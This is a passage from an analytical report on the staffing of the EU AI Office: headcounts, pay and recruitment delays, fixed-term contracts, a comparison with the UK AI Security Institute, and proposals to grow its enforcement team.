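| Date | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned staff of the whole Office at its launch |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office, with about 30 working on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole Office, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit, A.3 |
| July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models |
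| July 2026 | 71 | Units A.2 and A.3 together |
| September 2026 | About 40 | The AI Safety unit, A.3 |

The Commission expected the Office to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months later, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, put the number at around 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). He also complained that the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 people for the Act, but then spread its new staff across the whole Office.

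The AI Office had more than 140 staff by 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave that figure in a reply to a Polish MEP, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In autumn 2025 the Office had told Transformer that it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160 staff, so it must have hired fewer people than it planned or lost some of those it had.

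The lower figures from July 2026 cover only part of the Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which is presumably A.3. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives 71 for A.2 and A.3 combined, so if both reports are right, A.2 had 35. Stan's figure is slightly below the "over 40" in Virkkunen's reply and the roughly 40 people the New York Times found in the safety unit in September, according to Uuk. The difference could come from the dates or from different ways of counting trainees and seconded experts.

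Reports of planned additions vary too, from 38 to 53. The larger number comes from the financial statement for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the amendment, the Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI systems in very large online platforms. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 more full-time equivalents for this, according to a question-and-answer document from the Council of the EU. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* adds that the new staff would manage a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems.

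The Associated Press reported the figure of 38 on 31 July 2026. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Council document mentions 15 full-time equivalents alongside the 53, and 53 minus 15 is 38. The Commission may have planned to cover 15 of the jobs another way, such as by moving existing staff, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. The 38 are probably the "about 40" contract agent openings that DG CONNECT advertised that month for 2027. If so, most of the new team had yet to apply when the news reports appeared, and adding the two figures would count the same jobs twice.

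### Recruits and empty posts

Some specialists with good alternatives have chosen the AI Office. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Transformer, which named all three, did not report what contracts they have. Most of the Office's outside specialists are contract agents, so at least some people with this kind of background have probably accepted fixed-term jobs.

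Petropoulos and Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, pointed out in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that two senior posts, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were still unfilled more than 100 days after the Office was set up. They feared that the Commission would choose an adviser from its own officials, few of whom could have the scientific standing to attract other researchers to Brussels.

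The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate as the new lead scientific adviser. He is an outsider, a professor of computer science at Oxford who works on the safety and verification of AI systems. The Commission announced its choice at the end of July 2026, about 19 months after applications closed and three days before the Office's enforcement powers began.

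The safety unit still had no permanent head in autumn 2025, and the Commission's July 2026 announcement doesn't mention one. It is unclear who holds the post now.

Neither case is good evidence about the 3b contract, which the Commission cannot use for a head of unit. If the Commission also struggled to fill a more senior, better-paid post, something other than the contract is probably at least part of the cause.

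### What critics blame

Pay is the most common complaint. Transformer found lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job notices, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave the Commission little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Petropoulos and Reddel made the same point about the adviser's post.

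Slow recruitment is another problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited for the Office to process their applications. This is plausible, given how long the March 2024 calls took. Those who drop out are also likely to be the ones with the most offers.

The Commission also recruits from a small pool. Its staff must normally be EU citizens, and few AI experts are, according to Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the think tank Interface. Many of those few move to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities with more AI companies and laboratories, such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. Baneth said the Commission also faces political pressure to balance nationalities, although he doubted any written rule requires it.

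None of these critics names contract length as a cause, and neither does Voss, who complains about how few people the Commission decided to hire. This is only weak evidence that contract length doesn't matter, since researchers put off by "one year, renewable" don't apply and so can't be interviewed. A short first contract could also make the other problems worse. Someone who leaves a permanent job in Amsterdam for a one-year contract in Brussels takes a risk as well as a pay cut. But a postdoctoral researcher may be used to short contracts and see a possible six years as fairly secure.

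### The UK AI Security Institute

Critics of the AI Office often compare it with the UK institute, which the British government launched in 2023. By August 2025 the institute employed around 250 people, twice as many as the AI Office, whose total also includes units for robotics and innovation. About 90 of the institute's staff had technical jobs, which was about twice the size of the Office's entire safety unit in 2026.

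The UK institute and the AI Office differ less in growth than in size. According to Voss, the institute had over 150 people in December 2024, so it grew by roughly two-thirds in the following eight months. The AI Office grew by nearly half, from about 85 people to more than 125, in a slightly longer period. But the institute started much faster. In its first three months it hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, according to Petropoulos and Reddel. Its later recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

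Transformer gives several reasons for the gap. The institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates, and it began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. It also accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, so a French or Polish researcher can apply to both bodies, while a British or Indian one can normally apply only to the institute.

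The work also differs. The institute studies advanced models and has no AI law to enforce, so its researchers can spend their time on research. AI Office staff have to produce evidence that will hold up in court if a company challenges a decision, and some researchers will find that less appealing. Others may prefer it because the Office, unlike the institute, can compel companies to hand over information.

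The two employers differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of contract length. Transformer did not report whether the institute's jobs are permanent. If they are also fixed-term, the institute's growth would suggest that specialists will accept an end date when the pay is high enough and recruitment is fast enough. If they are permanent, that would be another of the institute's many advantages over the AI Office.

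### Keeping people who know the cases

A fixed term limits how long the Office can keep a specialist, whatever its effect on recruitment. A technology specialist who joined as a 3b agent on 1 October 2024 must leave by 30 September 2030 under the six-year limit. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so the specialist can spend at most four years and two months on enforcement, after almost two years of preparing for it.

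A specialist who stays four years may not see many cases through from start to finish. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. At two of these stages, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, which makes the case longer.

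Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months of August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph also notes that the team responsible had years of experience enforcing competition law. The AI Office has no such history, so most of its knowledge of enforcement will come from what its staff learn on the first cases.

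The Commission made the problem worse by hiring in batches. Most of the 27 technology specialists from the 2024 rounds will reach their contract limit in late 2030 or in 2031, so the safety unit of about 40 people could lose much of its technical experience in a single year. Any specialists who came as seconded national experts will have to leave earlier, after four years.

The Commission has some ways to limit the loss of expertise when the 2024 group's contracts end. Many of the officials who supervise the contract agents will still be there in 2031. People who join in 2027 could work beside the 2024 group for three years or more before taking over its cases. The Commission could also hold a competition for AI specialists before 2030, so that some of the 2024 group could stay as officials.

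The known departures so far have had little to do with the six-year limit. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts found by Transformer. The Office was then about a year old, so nobody could have reached the limit there, although a one-year contract could have expired. Their reasons are not public, but the UK institute does similar work with fewer restrictions on pay, which fits the complaints about salaries better than a complaint about contract length.

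### Arguments for fixed terms

One argument for fixed terms is that hiring officials is slow and depends on vacant permanent posts. The AI Office had to find dozens of specialists before the Act's deadlines, and an open competition would hardly have been quicker than a call for contract agents. But hiring contract agents has also been slow in practice. Flexible funding lets a department add 40 people without creating posts, but it also makes it easy to let their contracts lapse when money is short.

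Fixed terms may also keep the Office's knowledge up to date. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that good rules require people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". AI companies change their methods quickly, and someone who left one in 2024 will know much less about current practice by 2030. Regular turnover brings in people who have seen the newer methods while working at these companies.

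This argument is stronger for some jobs than others. An evaluator who tests each new model keeps learning, perhaps faster than many people in industry, and a lawyer's knowledge of investigations becomes more valuable with time. The Office can also get fresh knowledge without making anyone leave, by appointing members of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to evaluate a model. But outside experts cannot replace a permanent team, and Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

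Another objection is that fixed-term staff may leave for the AI companies they oversee. A 3b agent who has evaluated models for six years will know how the Office chooses its cases and what its tests tend to miss. AI companies would pay well for that knowledge, and the agent must find a new employer when the contract ends. An investigator who hopes to work for a company might also treat that company more leniently.

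Permanent officials can also leave for industry, under the same two-year restrictions. But if the Commission refuses to let an official take a company job, the official can usually stay, whereas a contract agent at the end of six years cannot. The Office benefits from hiring people from industry, as the recruit from Google shows. The more strictly the Commission applies its rules on later jobs, the less attractive the contract becomes to the specialists it most wants.

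### Proposals for more staff

Most proposals are about the number of staff. In December 2024 Voss asked for more than 200 people in units A.2 and A.3 by the end of 2025, to match what Virkkunen had promised for the Digital Services Act team. Seven months after that deadline, the two units had 71. Voss raised the subject again in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Uuk reports that he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

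A later proposal is for 160 people by 2030. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least that many to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts then asked the Commission for 160 in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (September 2026), an article on the Czech site AI Founders. The article describes the existing 36 people as Europe's entire enforcement team, which leaves out unit A.2 and the national authorities.

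Even reaching 160 staff would take more recruitment than the headline figures imply. If the Commission fills all 40 openings in 2027 and nobody leaves, A.2 and A.3 will have about 111 people at the end of that year. They would then need 49 more, which is a low estimate because A.2 also has work unrelated to general-purpose models. The Commission would also have to replace up to 27 of the technology specialists hired in 2024 as they reach their limits. That would bring the number of recruits needed after 2027 to as many as 76, over 50% more than the original 49. The Omnibus has also given the Office more systems to supervise, so some of the new staff will be working on those.

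If the Office became an EU agency, it could offer specialists 2(f) contracts, which can become permanent. However, according to the Council of the EU document, the new enforcement powers do not require this change in legal status.
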